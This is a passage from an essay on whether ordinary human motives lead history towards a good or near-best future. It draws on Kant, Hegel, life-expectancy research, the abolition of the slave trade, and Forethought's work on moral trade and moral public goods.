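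The same rivalry makes life without law unbearable, so people accept laws that limit everyone's freedom. Kant thought their rivalry does the most good under these laws. He compares people to trees, which grow crooked when they stand alone but straight in a forest, where each has to reach upwards for light that the others would take.

States are in the same position as individuals without laws. They arm, fight and run up debts until they are exhausted enough to join a league that can settle their disputes. Rivalry also gives rulers a reason to treat their subjects better, because a king who stops his subjects from pursuing their own welfare damages commerce and weakens his country against its rivals. Ambitious kings therefore gradually remove such restrictions.

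Part of this has happened. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. But the founders wanted to prevent another war, so they were aiming at peace, and war gave them a reason to. Kant seems to have expected as much. He wrote that a just constitution requires a correct idea of what one would be, long experience, and the good will to accept it. It also requires somebody to enforce the law, and any enforcer is a human being who will abuse his power unless someone restrains him. Kant thought people could never solve this problem completely.

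Kant also anticipated the coincidence objection. He asked whether states might collide at random, like atoms, until they happened to fall into an arrangement that lasted, and he called this "a fortunate accident that could hardly occur". He saw two other possibilities. Discord might lead to nothing good and perhaps ruin civilisation, or nature might have a plan, which he also called Providence. He preferred the plan, mainly because every organ of an animal seems to have a purpose, so it would be odd to find purpose in the parts of nature and none in the whole. Biologists since Darwin have explained organs without purpose, which leaves that argument with little support.

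Rivalry explains why people might want to escape lawlessness, but not why they would end up at peace rather than in ruins. Kant relied on nature's plan to explain that. If that plan is real and someone made it, then someone did aim at the good result. But Kant committed to the plan only cautiously. *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009) explains that he was offering an "idea" in his technical sense, a concept that guides inquiry and helps make it systematic. He even hoped that histories written this way would help bring the result about, because rulers who wanted lasting fame would see what later generations would honour. A historian who wrote for that purpose would be aiming at the result, like the shipowner who pays sailors to reach an island he has chosen.

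By Kant's own standard, a league of lawful states would still be far from the best outcome. Laws can make people behave well without making them good, and he dismissed anything good that lacks a morally good disposition as pretence and "glittering misery". He also did not think that nature was arranging things for people's happiness, since in his view each generation works towards a result that only the last will enjoy.

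### Hegel on reason and the passions

Hegel was less cautious. In lectures he gave in Berlin in the 1820s, translated as *Hegel's Philosophy of History* (1953), he claimed that reason governs the world and that history is the growth of people's awareness that they are free. On his very crude account, people in the ancient East knew only that one man, the despot, was free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some people were, and Christian Europe came to know that everyone is.

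Hegel thought that very few people had worked for this on purpose. Most had acted from need, ambition or self-interest, and he held that nobody achieves anything great without passion. Julius Caesar fought his rivals to protect his position, honour and safety. By winning he became sole ruler of Rome, which Hegel believed was necessary at that time. Hegel used the phrase "cunning of Reason" for the way individuals exhaust and destroy one another pursuing their own ends while the larger purpose advances unharmed.

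Hegel's mechanism is that actions have consequences that nobody intended. In one of his examples, a man sets fire to an enemy's house out of revenge. The fire spreads to other houses, ruins people he had no quarrel with, perhaps kills some of them, and brings punishment on him. This result is unintended but terrible, and nothing in the example suggests that unintended results tend to be good. In a second example, which ends better, a builder uses fire, wind and water to prepare the materials for a house, and the house then keeps out fire, wind and rain. Hegel thought that human passions similarly build a legal order that restrains them, but the builder in his example intended to build a house.

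So the direction comes entirely from Hegel's claim that reason governs the world. He also said that God governs it and that history is the carrying out of God's plan. This reintroduces an aim and makes the claim very hard to test. Hegel called history a "slaughter-bench" and its happy periods blank pages, and he held that whatever doesn't accord with the plan has only a worthless kind of existence. Anyone who can set disasters aside like this will find progress in any history, so Hegel's finding it in ours is poor evidence that it is there.

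The Canadian philosopher John Leslie argued in *Value and Existence* (1979) that the universe exists because it is good that it should. On his view, the ethical need for a good world can be enough to produce one, without a creator to act on it. If goodness can explain what exists, a good future requires nobody to aim at it and would not be a coincidence. The main objection is that the world contains a great deal of suffering, which is hard to explain if things exist because they are good. A supporter can reply that reality contains many worlds, including every one that is better than nothing, and that ours is among the lesser ones. But a world with a mediocre future might also be better than nothing, so on this version the view no longer implies that our future will be good.

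### Longer lives

These philosophers give no independent reason to expect good results, so any argument for a tendency in history has to rest on what has happened. The most useful examples are those where intended causes can be distinguished from unintended ones. Life expectancy is a promising one. The world average more than doubled between 1870 and 2015, which nearly everyone regards as an improvement. If people lived longer simply because they had become richer, the pursuit of wealth would have produced an enormous benefit as a by-product.

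In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston tried to measure how much of the gain in life expectancy came from rising income. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period people in richer countries lived longer, though the benefit of extra income shrank as countries got richer. But the whole curve had also moved upwards, so that at the same level of income, people lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Growing richer moves a country along the curve and can't explain why the curve moved. Preston estimated that rising income accounted for only 10 to 25% of the gain between the 1930s and the 1960s. He thought the most important other cause was the spread of medical advances that followed from the germ theory of disease.

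He later checked whether better schooling and food might explain the movement of the curve. *Mortality and development revisited* reports that after he added literacy and nutrition to the calculation, a gain of 8.8 years in life expectancy in poorer countries between 1940 and 1970 remained unexplained.

Other researchers have found that the answer depends on the period. Mackenbach and Looman (2013), in *Life expectancy and national income in Europe, 1900-2008*, attribute between two-thirds and four-fifths of Europe's gains before 1960 to upward shifts of the curve, but only a quarter to a half of the gains after that. Before 1960, health improved mainly because fewer people died of infectious diseases, which countries could control without being rich. After 1960, it improved mainly because fewer people died of heart disease and strokes, and this depended much more on national income. However,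 *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* finds that the curve continued to shift upward there between the 1960s and the 2010s, especially among men with high incomes.

The longest view comes from the economic historian Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *Health, income, and the Preston curve*, who covers the years from 1870 to 2015. He doesn't count every added year of life equally. Instead, he converts a life expectancy of *x* years into an index:

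index = ln(65 / (85 − *x*)) / ln(65)

The index rises faster when lives are already long. An increase from 70 years to 80 adds more than five times as much as an increase from 30 to 40. He argues that gains at the higher end are harder to achieve, and that people who live longer also tend to have more healthy years.

He then asks what would have happened if only incomes had changed. With the incomes of 2015 and the curve of 1870, the world's index would have risen from 0.034 to 0.226. Its predicted level in 2015 was 0.439, so on this calculation income explains 0.192 of a rise of 0.405, or 47%. Starting from the curve of 2015 and putting incomes back to their level in 1870 gives 53%. He takes the average of the two methods, and does the same for each shorter period:

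| Period | Share of the gain from rising income | Share from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1970–2015 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 1870–2015 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

An even split over the whole period doesn't contradict Preston, whose estimate covered only a few decades in the middle. The index also gives extra weight to recent gains, and income contributed more to those than to the gains between 1913 and 1950. The earlier gains remain the clearest evidence that health could improve without growth. Between 1929 and 1933, world income per person fell by 3.2% a year while the health index rose by 2.6% a year.

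Prados de la Escosura credits the second column to medical knowledge, but he calculated it by subtraction, so it includes everything except income. The figures for 1950 to 1970 are a reason for caution. They imply that causes other than income contributed almost nothing while antibiotics were spreading round the world, which would be surprising. He points out that countries with high incomes in 1950 had better health than countries with the same incomes in 1970, possibly because they also had better education and more political freedom. If so, his comparison understates what medicine achieved.

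Income may even be the wrong thing to measure. Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, compared income with schooling, using data for 1970 to 2015. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in schooling went with a rise of 0.40 standard deviations in life expectancy. The figure for income was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that education made people both richer and healthier, so wealth and health rose together without one necessarily causing the other. Prados de la Escosura partly disagrees, finding that life expectancy also rose among countries with the same level of schooling, above all between 1913 and 1950.

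None of these studies separates the effects people intended from those they didn't. Richer cities could afford sewers, but they built them to prevent disease. Schools also improved health, though many parents probably sent their children there with jobs in mind. The most direct evidence of deliberate effort is in child mortality. Between 1990 and 2010, deaths among young children in the countries with the highest rates fell faster than mothers' schooling would have predicted, which Lutz and Kebede attribute to massive international health campaigns.

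A large part of the gain in lifespan came from people who were trying to stop others from dying, so longer lives were not simply a by-product of growth. But an engineer who builds a sewer to prevent cholera may be aiming only at that particular good. Longer lives are therefore good evidence of what such efforts can achieve together, but weak evidence that anyone has to aim at whatever is best. Deliberate effort can also be disastrous. The health index fell in the late 1950s because of deaths in China during the Great Leap Forward, a government campaign to transform the country.

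### The end of the slave trade

Merchants and planters built up the Atlantic slave trade because it was profitable. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic interests also ended it. On his account, Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 when its sugar colonies in the West Indies were in decline and no longer worth protecting. If he was right, self-interest corrected one of the worst wrongs it had produced. John Millar thought something similar had happened when owners found that paying wages was cheaper than using force.

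Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Britain acted against its economic interest, because British slavery was at the height of its potential. According to The New York Review of Books, he based this on Britain's overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on heavily. The value of trade with the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after Parliament cut off the supply of enslaved Africans. Drescher concluded that public campaigning had forced the government to act.

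Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave traders as well. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated what Britain lost in the whole effort. Abolition sacrificed the interests of sugar producers in the British West Indies, whose output was worth about 4% of Britain's national income in 1805 and 1806. Between 1807 and 1867, more than 5,000 British people died in the campaign, and it cost an average of nearly 2% of national income a year, which adds up to more than a full year's national income.

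British politicians voted repeatedly on whether to end the naval patrols against the slave trade off West Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes research by Gwee and Tan on these votes. The patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit, and the navy continued them even during the Crimean War. Gwee and Tan found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting them. The post is somewhat stronger evidence because its author normally explains politics by interests. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, likewise argues that the trade was deliberately ended by people who had come to regard it as an unconscionable violation of human rights, with international treaties and courts as important tools. She rejects the view that industrial capitalism let it die out on its own.

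Britain's campaign is an extreme case, since Kaufmann and Pape chose it as the most expensive moral effort by any country in modern history. It shows that deliberate effort can end a profitable wrong, but not how often wrongs end this way. The campaigners also depended on means that others had created for other reasons, since they could hardly have stopped slave ships in the Atlantic without the powerful navy Britain had built up to fight its rivals. This fits Kant's idea that rivalry can serve good ends nobody intended, but the rivalry supplied only the ships, and the same navy could have protected the slave trade.

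### A harm that nobody sought

Hardly anyone wanted the suffering that factory farming causes, but crowded sheds cut costs, so farms that used them could undersell those that didn't. Kant praised this kind of competition because he thought it improved people, just as competing for air and sunlight makes the trees in a forest grow straight.

By Forethought's figures, people now kill about 200 million chickens a day, or roughly nine a year for every person alive. Suppose that modern progress makes an average year of human life better by some amount. If each chicken's life is bad by more than a ninth of that amount, the yearly harm to chickens alone outweighs the yearly benefit to people. Nobody knows how much a chicken suffers, and someone who thinks it suffers very little can still see the past century as a great success. But anyone who uses that century as evidence that history tends towards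 the good first has to judge how bad chickens' lives are.

The two trends also share some causes. Growing wealth helped people live longer and also let them buy much more meat, so what produced the first result did nothing to prevent the second.

### Why values changed

The British public turned against the slave trade because its values had changed. If education or wisdom keeps improving people's values, history might tend towards the good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that views about slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the past few centuries. It cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, people generally become less traditional and more concerned with self-expression. Most governments that aren't democratic now pretend to be, which would have looked bizarre two hundred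 years ago.

Researchers disagree about how far values are converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that countries' values had moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see several possible explanations for past convergence that give no reason to expect further improvement. One is that liberal values spread round the world in a single wave, and other values could easily have spread instead. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

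Another explanation is that industrial economies reward liberal and egalitarian values, perhaps because societies that hold them grow faster. This resembles Kant's argument that kings grant freedom to stay powerful. This mechanism would stop working once states no longer needed human workers.

Pressure to conform could also be responsible, since countries that share values can more easily trade and avoid war. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such pressure spreads the values of whoever is powerful, good or bad, as the long history of religious conversion by conquest shows.

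All of these explanations could be partly true, but they explain some changes better than others. An economic explanation of Britain's campaign against the slave trade has to account for what the campaign cost Britain. Conformity doesn't fit well either, since Britain was mostly applying pressure rather than yielding to it. The campaign would fit easily into a contingent wave, which might have turned out differently if a few votes in Parliament had gone the other way.

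### Judging the past by our own values

Another problem with counting these changes as improvements is that the same history produced both modern values and the people who now judge them, so it is unsurprising that those people approve. Forethought calls it trivial that values have moved towards modern values over time.

A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a society's values wander at random, taking one step of typical length *s* each century in no particular direction. Then the average squared distance between its present values and those it held *t* centuries ago is

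(distance)² = *t* × *s*²

If a society's values drift at random, its values of four centuries ago will typically be twice as far from its present ones as its values of one century ago. A historian who takes present values as the standard will see a long approach towards the truth, even though the drift had no direction. Historians five centuries later who judge by their own values will also see an approach towards the truth, but they will have a different set of values in mind.

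This objection doesn't apply to some improvements, because people in the past would have agreed with them. Parents in 1870 didn't want their children to die, and people on slave ships wanted to be free. Changes that earlier generations would have rejected are much more doubtful as improvements. People also easily overlook what has got worse by their own standards, partly because pointing it out can be taboo. A utilitarian, for instance, might count the great rise in imprisonment as a moral loss, along with excessive caution that kept useful medicines from patients.

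Something that causes real moral progress might still leave the worst remaining problems untouched. Groups that suffered discrimination and cruelty helped to end it by arguing, protesting and going on strike. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published his life story in 1789 and travelled round Britain promoting it. Chickens can't do anything similar, and neither can people who haven't been born, including those who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. Other people can speak for them, as many British campaigners who had never been enslaved spoke for those who were. But those campaigners could rely on victims' testimony, and a movement on behalf of animals or unborn people has to persuade the public without it.

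### From improvement to a near-best future

Taken together, the record gives some support to the idea that ordinary motives make human life better, at least in ways that nearly everybody wants. It gives much less support to the idea that they lead to a near-best future, because a weaker tendency would have produced the same record. Here is an example with invented starting probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking at history | Chance of a record like ours if it is true | Probability afterwards |
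|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motives lead to a near-best future | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary motives improve life but stop far short of the best | 60% | 90% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary motives have no tendency to improve life | 35% | 30% | 15.2% |

The record makes the third hypothesis much less likely and raises the probabilities of the other two in the same proportion, so the odds between them remain twelve to one. Someone who began by thinking a near-best future unlikely should therefore still think so after reading about two centuries of falling death rates. If she also thinks that the harm of factory farming outweighs the gains to people, she should describe the record differently, and it may no longer support even the case for improvement.

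The first two hypotheses both predict that parents will try to keep their children alive. They differ about what a society will do once it has solved the problems that almost everyone wants to solve, such as disease and poverty, and still has most of its resources left. No society has reached that point, so the two hypotheses can't yet be distinguished.

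## How little aiming would be enough?

Some people already try to bring about whatever is best, so the future will fall somewhere between a world in which nobody aims at the good and one in which everybody does. If there is only a little aiming, it might come from a few people who care about the good a great deal, and they would have to win the cooperation of everybody else. Or nearly everyone might care about the good slightly, and they would have to find a way to act together.

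### If nearly everyone aimed at the good

At the far end of the range, most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. If good conditions reliably had this effect, even a world dictator would probably end up steering towards a near-best future. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people believe something like this, including people who doubt that objective moral truths exist.

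Moorhouse and MacAskill think such wide agreement is unlikely. One reason people's values look similar today is that nobody has reflected on them for very long. Superintelligent advisers would let everyone take that reflection much further, and people's values may then diverge, like two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

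Even if there are objective moral truths, people might not act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is right always gives a person some motive to do it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would motivate them to act against their own interests, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth without changing how they act.

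If morality instead depends on people's attitudes, little would lead them to agree on the details. Even two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had, produce the most pleasure for the resources they use. If they disagree, and the best experiences are far better than the rest, each might regard the other's ideal world as nearly worthless.

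Even a weak concern for the good could direct most of the wealth people have left once they have everything they want for themselves. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as a wish to own as many galaxies as possible. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

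### A minority on its own

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano estimated that altruists would be responsible for most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. By their own standards, altruists should do at least as much good with a given amount of resources as anyone else, since they could copy what other people do. He suspected they would do many times more, because selfish people have little reason to create happy new people.

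The estimate requires altruists to be about a hundred times as effective as everybody else. If they have 1% of the resources and do *k* times as much good with each unit as other people do, then

altruists' share of the value = *k* / (*k* + 99)

which passes one-half when *k* is more than 99.

A group can create most of the world's value and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. Suppose altruists control 1% of resources and put them to the best possible use, while everyone else does a thousandth as much good per unit. The altruists then create 91% of the world's value, yet on a linear view the future is only about 1.1% as good as it could have been. To get anywhere near a mostly-great future, they would have to influence how the other 99% is used.

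### Trading with everyone else

They might do this through *moral trade*, in which each side accepts an exchange because it improves the world by that side's own moral view. On a small scale, someone who hates to see birds in cages can buy a caged bird and set it free. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if the target is narrow, a near-best future is most likely to come about through trade on a much larger scale between a minority who aim at the good and everybody else. They think this minority could be as small as roughly one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

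In the main example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

A made-up example shows how much a small group could gain from such a trade. Suppose the utilitarians start with a claim to 1% of every galaxy, and everyone else cares only about the Milky Way. The utilitarians trade their 1% of the Milky Way for everyone else's claims to all the other galaxies. The majority now has all of the Milky Way instead of 99%, and the utilitarians have all of the other galaxies, some 20 billion, instead of 1% of each. If the utilitarians are right about what is best, the future goes from 1% of its possible value to nearly all of it, even though most people pursued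 only what they wanted for the Milky Way.

Groups could also trade because one is more patient than another, or more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Even people with nearly opposite aims can sometimes gain from trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in them. If they fight for total control with equal chances of winning, each side expects a result worth 50 out of 100. But the welfarists could remove the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as most insects, and keep some of every species. If both sides value this compromise at 60, both should prefer it to fighting.

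### When trade fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill's example works because the majority want only one galaxy. If both sides want every galaxy, they can't divide them this way. A hybrid good, such as a society both blissful and wise, might satisfy them, but there may not be one if both want something very specific. Similar values can even make a deal harder to reach. Two people who agree that worship is what matters but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

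This problem could grow as people get richer, because they will satisfy their limited wishes and turn to their unlimited ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people who want resources without limit. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then 99 times as many people would be competing with the altruists to use the distant galaxies for something else. On a linear view, and with no hybrid good, about one person in twenty would need to be an altruist for altruists to secure half the resources, assuming they all agreed on the correct view.

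Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who has worked at Forethought, is similarly doubtful about compromise. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the correct view, and that a world following no particular moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, compromise is well worth having, but it doesn't produce a mostly-great future.

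Some people may not want to compromise at all. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. She could create a value of *M*² with all the available matter, *M*, but only *M*²/4 with half of it. She would rather take an even chance of getting everything, which is worth *M*²/2 on average, than accept half for certain.

Other trades are possible only if people make them early. Two people who don't yet know what they will value after long reflection might agree now to share resources between whatever views they end up with. Once they know, the more powerful one has less reason to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers making some of these deals before people have time to reflect seriously, though many people think lasting agreements should wait until we know more.

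Bargaining also lets people make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to do good with, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat.

A note to Forethought's essay illustrates the possible damage with a case in which people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can, and put the other 99% to the best use. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future still has 0.99 − 0.01, or 98%, of its possible value. If they count a hundred times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and also be acceptable to everyone. Without such threats, trade would look promising on every kind of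 view discussed in the essay except the linear ones.

Trade also needs people with good values to have some power. Suppose one person in a thousand has such values. If the people in power resemble a random sample of everyone, a single ruler has a 0.1% chance of having them, a ruling group of ten has about a 1% chance of including someone who does, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. *How to make the future better* makes the related argument that a world under one dictator loses the benefits of trade.

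Spreading power widely doesn't guarantee that trade will work, because a majority can ban what a minority values. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which some people value highly and most people don't miss. A future majority could ban the best experiences available without realising how good they were.

### When everyone cares a little

Trade between people with linear views looks more promising if they have a shared concern as well as private wishes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each wants as much as possible of both, but values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared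 good.

Left to themselves, all of them choose simulations. If one galaxy of simulations is worth 1 to its owner, each person ends up with 1. If they all switch, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth 0.001 per galaxy:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Each is a thousand times better off by her own standards. In general, equal owners gain from switching if their number exceeds the factor by which each prefers her private use, so 2,000 owners would gain and 500 would lose.

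The difficulty is that each owner does better still if everybody else switches and she doesn't:

| What the other 999,999 owners do | Value to her if she keeps her galaxy for herself | Value to her if she switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep theirs for themselves | 1 | 0.001 |
| Switch | 1,000.999 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, she gains 0.999 by keeping her galaxy. If everyone reasons this way, nobody switches and each gets 1 instead of 1,000. Economists call this *free-riding*. Milton Friedman described it in charity in 1962, as Forethought notes. Poverty distressed him, so he would benefit if it were relieved, but he would benefit just as much if somebody else paid for it as if he did.

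Governments usually deal with free-riding by taxing people, and Forethought considers this the best remedy so far. An owner who would never give up her galaxy alone can happily vote for a law that makes everyone give up theirs. But the law also binds people who don't care about the shared good, and a good that only a minority cares about may get nothing. Social pressure could also help, but it works best in communities of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

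Forethought had hoped that people could instead sign voluntary contracts. Under an *assurance contract*, each person pays only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90%, each person may hope that the others will reach the threshold without her. In one example, where 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves, the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

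Larger groups don't always do better. Suppose 100 million people value the shared good at only 0.001% of their private one. If a contract succeeded, each of them would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900. By Forethought's equation, the chance of success is still only about 0.1%, although the paper gives an even lower figure of 0.001%.

Advanced technology could make things worse. If people could rewrite their own values, an owner might make herself stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask her to pay for it. She would do this to get more of what she originally wanted, and everyone else would have the same reason to do it.

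A stranger remedy is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe may contain a vast number of distant beings who make decisions much as we do. An owner can't affect them, but if she chooses the shared good, that is evidence that they are choosing it too. She can't expect them to give up their private wishes while she keeps hers, so she is no longer tempted to free-ride. Even a world dictator could be led to choose the shared good, but only if they accept this reasoning and believe that enough distant beings think the same way.

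### Wishes that don't fit the model

The thousandfold gain requires that people always want more of both goods, and that they spend more on the shared good when their money buys more of it. Many people today don't behave that way. Forethought observes that donors rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they had thought. If each of the million owners will devote 5% of her galaxy to the shared good whatever it achieves, together they will devote 5% with or without an agreement.

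Spreading power can even reduce what people spend on the shared good. Suppose one galaxy completely satisfies a person's private wishes, and she values a galaxy spent on the shared good at less than a millionth of that. If she were a dictator who owned a million galaxies, she would keep one and give the other 999,999 to the shared good, since she has no further private use for them. If instead a million people with her preferences owned one galaxy each, they would give none, because each would lose more than she gained even if they all gave.

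It is also unclear whether many people have such a faint concern. Christiano had introduced the idea in *Moral public goods*, a post about a kingdom where the nobles would all like everyone to give to the peasants but none finds it worthwhile to give alone. One commenter objected that the example works only if people are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give on their own. Another suspected that donors mainly want to see themselves as good people, since they would otherwise try harder to coordinate with other countries. Christiano thought many people treat giving like helping to pay for a local park. They want the result and are willing to contribute a share, even though it makes almost no difference.

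### What they agree to make

Even if people solve all these problems, the value of the future depends on what they agree to make. As an invented example, suppose that filling a galaxy with simulations of its owner achieves 0.1% of the value of the best use, and that the shared good achieves 5%. If everyone switches to the shared good, the future becomes fifty times better but is still only a tenth of the way to being mostly great. Forethought also mentions shared goals that would be worthless or bad, such as leaving vast regions of space empty or punishing wrongdoers too harshly.

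People may not even choose the good that appeals most widely. Suppose that a tenth of 10 billion people are nationalists from one country, who value a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. For one of these nationalists, each unit she contributes brings

with her fellow nationalists: 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million

with everyone: 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million

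She will prefer to cooperate with her own country. Humanity could make a similar choice by filling space with happy human-like minds, even if very different minds could have far better lives with the same resources.

### Whether a faint concern is an aim

Suppose an owner votes to turn all the galaxies over to happy civilisations, then learns that something else would be better. If she still prefers happy civilisations, she is aiming at a particular good, as Alice was when she went on helping the poor. A million people like her could create a near-best future without any of them aiming at the good. But it would take remarkable luck for people who wanted different things for themselves to all end up liking exactly the right thing.

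They might instead share a slight wish for *whatever* is best. They would then be aiming at the good, although each cared about it only a thousandth as much as she cared about her simulations, and this would explain why they had chosen the right thing. Their success would show that a very weak aim can be enough if nearly everyone has it and they can act together.

Even with an aim that weak, the owners would have reason to work together to find out what is best. An owner acting alone would hardly give up her galaxy to fund research in moral philosophy. But if research led them to a use of the galaxies that was twice as good, each owner would gain another 1,000, so they have the same reason to fund the research together as to fund the good itself. People who all care about one particular good would have no such reason to ask whether something else was better.

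### MacAskill's changing estimate

Because of these arguments about agreement and trade, MacAskill changed his estimate of the future's average value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what is possible to nearly 10%, and then to between 5 and 10%. In his summary for Forethought, he says the chance that some people will find the right values and trade with everyone else is enough to bring the figure "comfortably above 1%". He leaves out the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which could lower the figure.

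These figures are averages, so they don't directly give the chance of a mostly-great future. An average of 10% could mean a 10% chance of a best feasible future and nothing otherwise, or that every future achieves exactly 10%. If no future is worse than extinction, an average of 10% allows at most a 20% chance of a mostly-great future, because a 20% chance of reaching half the possible value already gives an average of 10%. An average of 5% allows at most a 10% chance.

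Small changes in the average still matter a lot. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of the possible value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of extinction, because either change would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of what is possible.

MacAskill published his range in August 2025, about six months before Forethought's model of moral public goods appeared. The model is a reason to choose a higher figure if you expect most people to care at least slightly about whatever is best and to still have governments that can tax them.
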